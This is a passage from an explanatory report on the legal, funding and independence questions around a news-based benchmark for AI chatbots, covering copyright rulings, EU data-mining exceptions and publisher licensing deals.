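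A September 2026 ruling matters more directly for court records. A federal appeals court upheld Thomson Reuters' win over Ross Intelligence, a startup that had built a legal search tool using material derived from Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in an opinion. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls the decision the first American appeals ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. The court held that copyright protects the headnotes, but Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) disputes this. Question writers can avoid the issue by working from the judge's opinion instead of a commercial summary.

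European Union copyright law has an exception for text and data mining, which it defines as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data" to generate information (Szpunar, 2026, in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*). A program that reads articles to write questions seems to fit that definition. The exception lets anyone copy "lawfully accessible" works for mining unless the publisher has opted out. A separate exception for research organisations has no opt-out, which favours a university team. Neither exception permits the team to publish the articles.

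Advocate General Szpunar advised the EU's highest court, which has yet to rule, that a chatbot is allowed to repeat facts from the news. In his advice, dated 3 November 2026, he said it may infringe a publisher's rights if it gets round a paywall, or if its answer follows the article's wording so closely that a reader no longer needs the original (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026).

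The case also shows that copying and accuracy are separate questions. A Hungarian site had reported a singer's wish to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Gemini's summary of the article mentioned a pool 25 metres long and complaints from critics, neither of which was in the original. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, reports that this answer probably did not infringe the site's rights, but it would have failed a test of whether answers match a supplied document.

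The emphasis on lawful access raises a problem for pipelines like LiveNewsBench's, which downloads articles through archiving services such as archive.today. If an archived copy comes from behind a paywall, the European exception may not cover it, which is why the budgets include subscriptions. Even a subscription may not permit automated copying, so the lawyers need to check its terms. The pipeline finds articles through Brave's search service, and News Corp is suing Brave for allegedly scraping its content and selling it to AI companies. If Brave had to drop News Corp's titles, the test would lose some of its sources.

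### Who could pay?

The two basic budgets come to about $150,000 and $644,000 a year. AI companies could easily afford either. The most Meta may pay News Corp in one year would fund the larger budget for more than 75 years. But a company that pays for a test might ask to see the questions early, or stop paying after a bad score. Ten companies could reduce this risk by each paying a tenth of the budget (about $64,000 a year for the larger test) into a fund they do not control. Their contracts should commit them for several years and give them no say over the questions or the publication of results.

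Governments can also commit money for years, but they have interests of their own. Many of the questions would be about official statistics and rulings for or against the state, and the US government has taken OpenAI's side in court. Foundations have less at stake in individual answers, and one already helped pay for the New Orleans investigation. But their grants usually end after a few years, and a monthly series loses much of its value if it stops. The Columbia team has promised quarterly updates to its human-checked questions for at least two years, depending on interest.

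Publishers could contribute stories instead of money, but they have a stake in how chatbots perform. Some are also suing the companies being tested and could cite poor scores in court, while others earn money from those companies. A publisher that supplies stories should therefore not choose which ones become questions, mark the answers or have a veto over the results.

The source of the reporting also affects independence. With published reporting, the team can choose any story and needs nobody's approval. A licensor can withdraw its articles if it dislikes the scores. Commissioning gives the team the most control, and it could even send reporters after facts that it expects a particular model to get wrong. The team could guard against this by publishing in advance its rules for choosing meetings and hearings, and by leaving the reporting to an independent editor.

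### When the publisher also supplies the model

A publisher that licenses stories for a test may also license them to a company whose model is taking the test. In November 2026, Anthropic made its first agreement to pay a news publisher, the Associated Press, according to *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026). Condé Nast's multi-year deal with Meta became public the same month, according to *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026). *Apple strikes AI deals with national, international and local news publishers* (Editor and Publisher) reports that Apple has offered partnerships to more than 20 news organisations for its Siri assistant.

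If such a deal includes a live feed, one company's model may receive a story in full while its rivals get only a search snippet or a paywall. An embargo fails if the feed delivers the story early. The main danger is to open-web tests, because recent deals are less often about training, according to a tracker described in The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026).

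Whether the feed is a problem depends on what the test compares. A test of finished products can fairly include the feed, since people who use a chatbot benefit from its licensed news, but a test of the models themselves should give them all the same search tool and switch off the companies' own. Either way, the team should ask each publisher which AI companies receive its stories and when, use several publishers, and report scores separately by publisher. If Claude did much better on questions from Associated Press stories than on the rest, and other models did not, the feed would be a likely reason.
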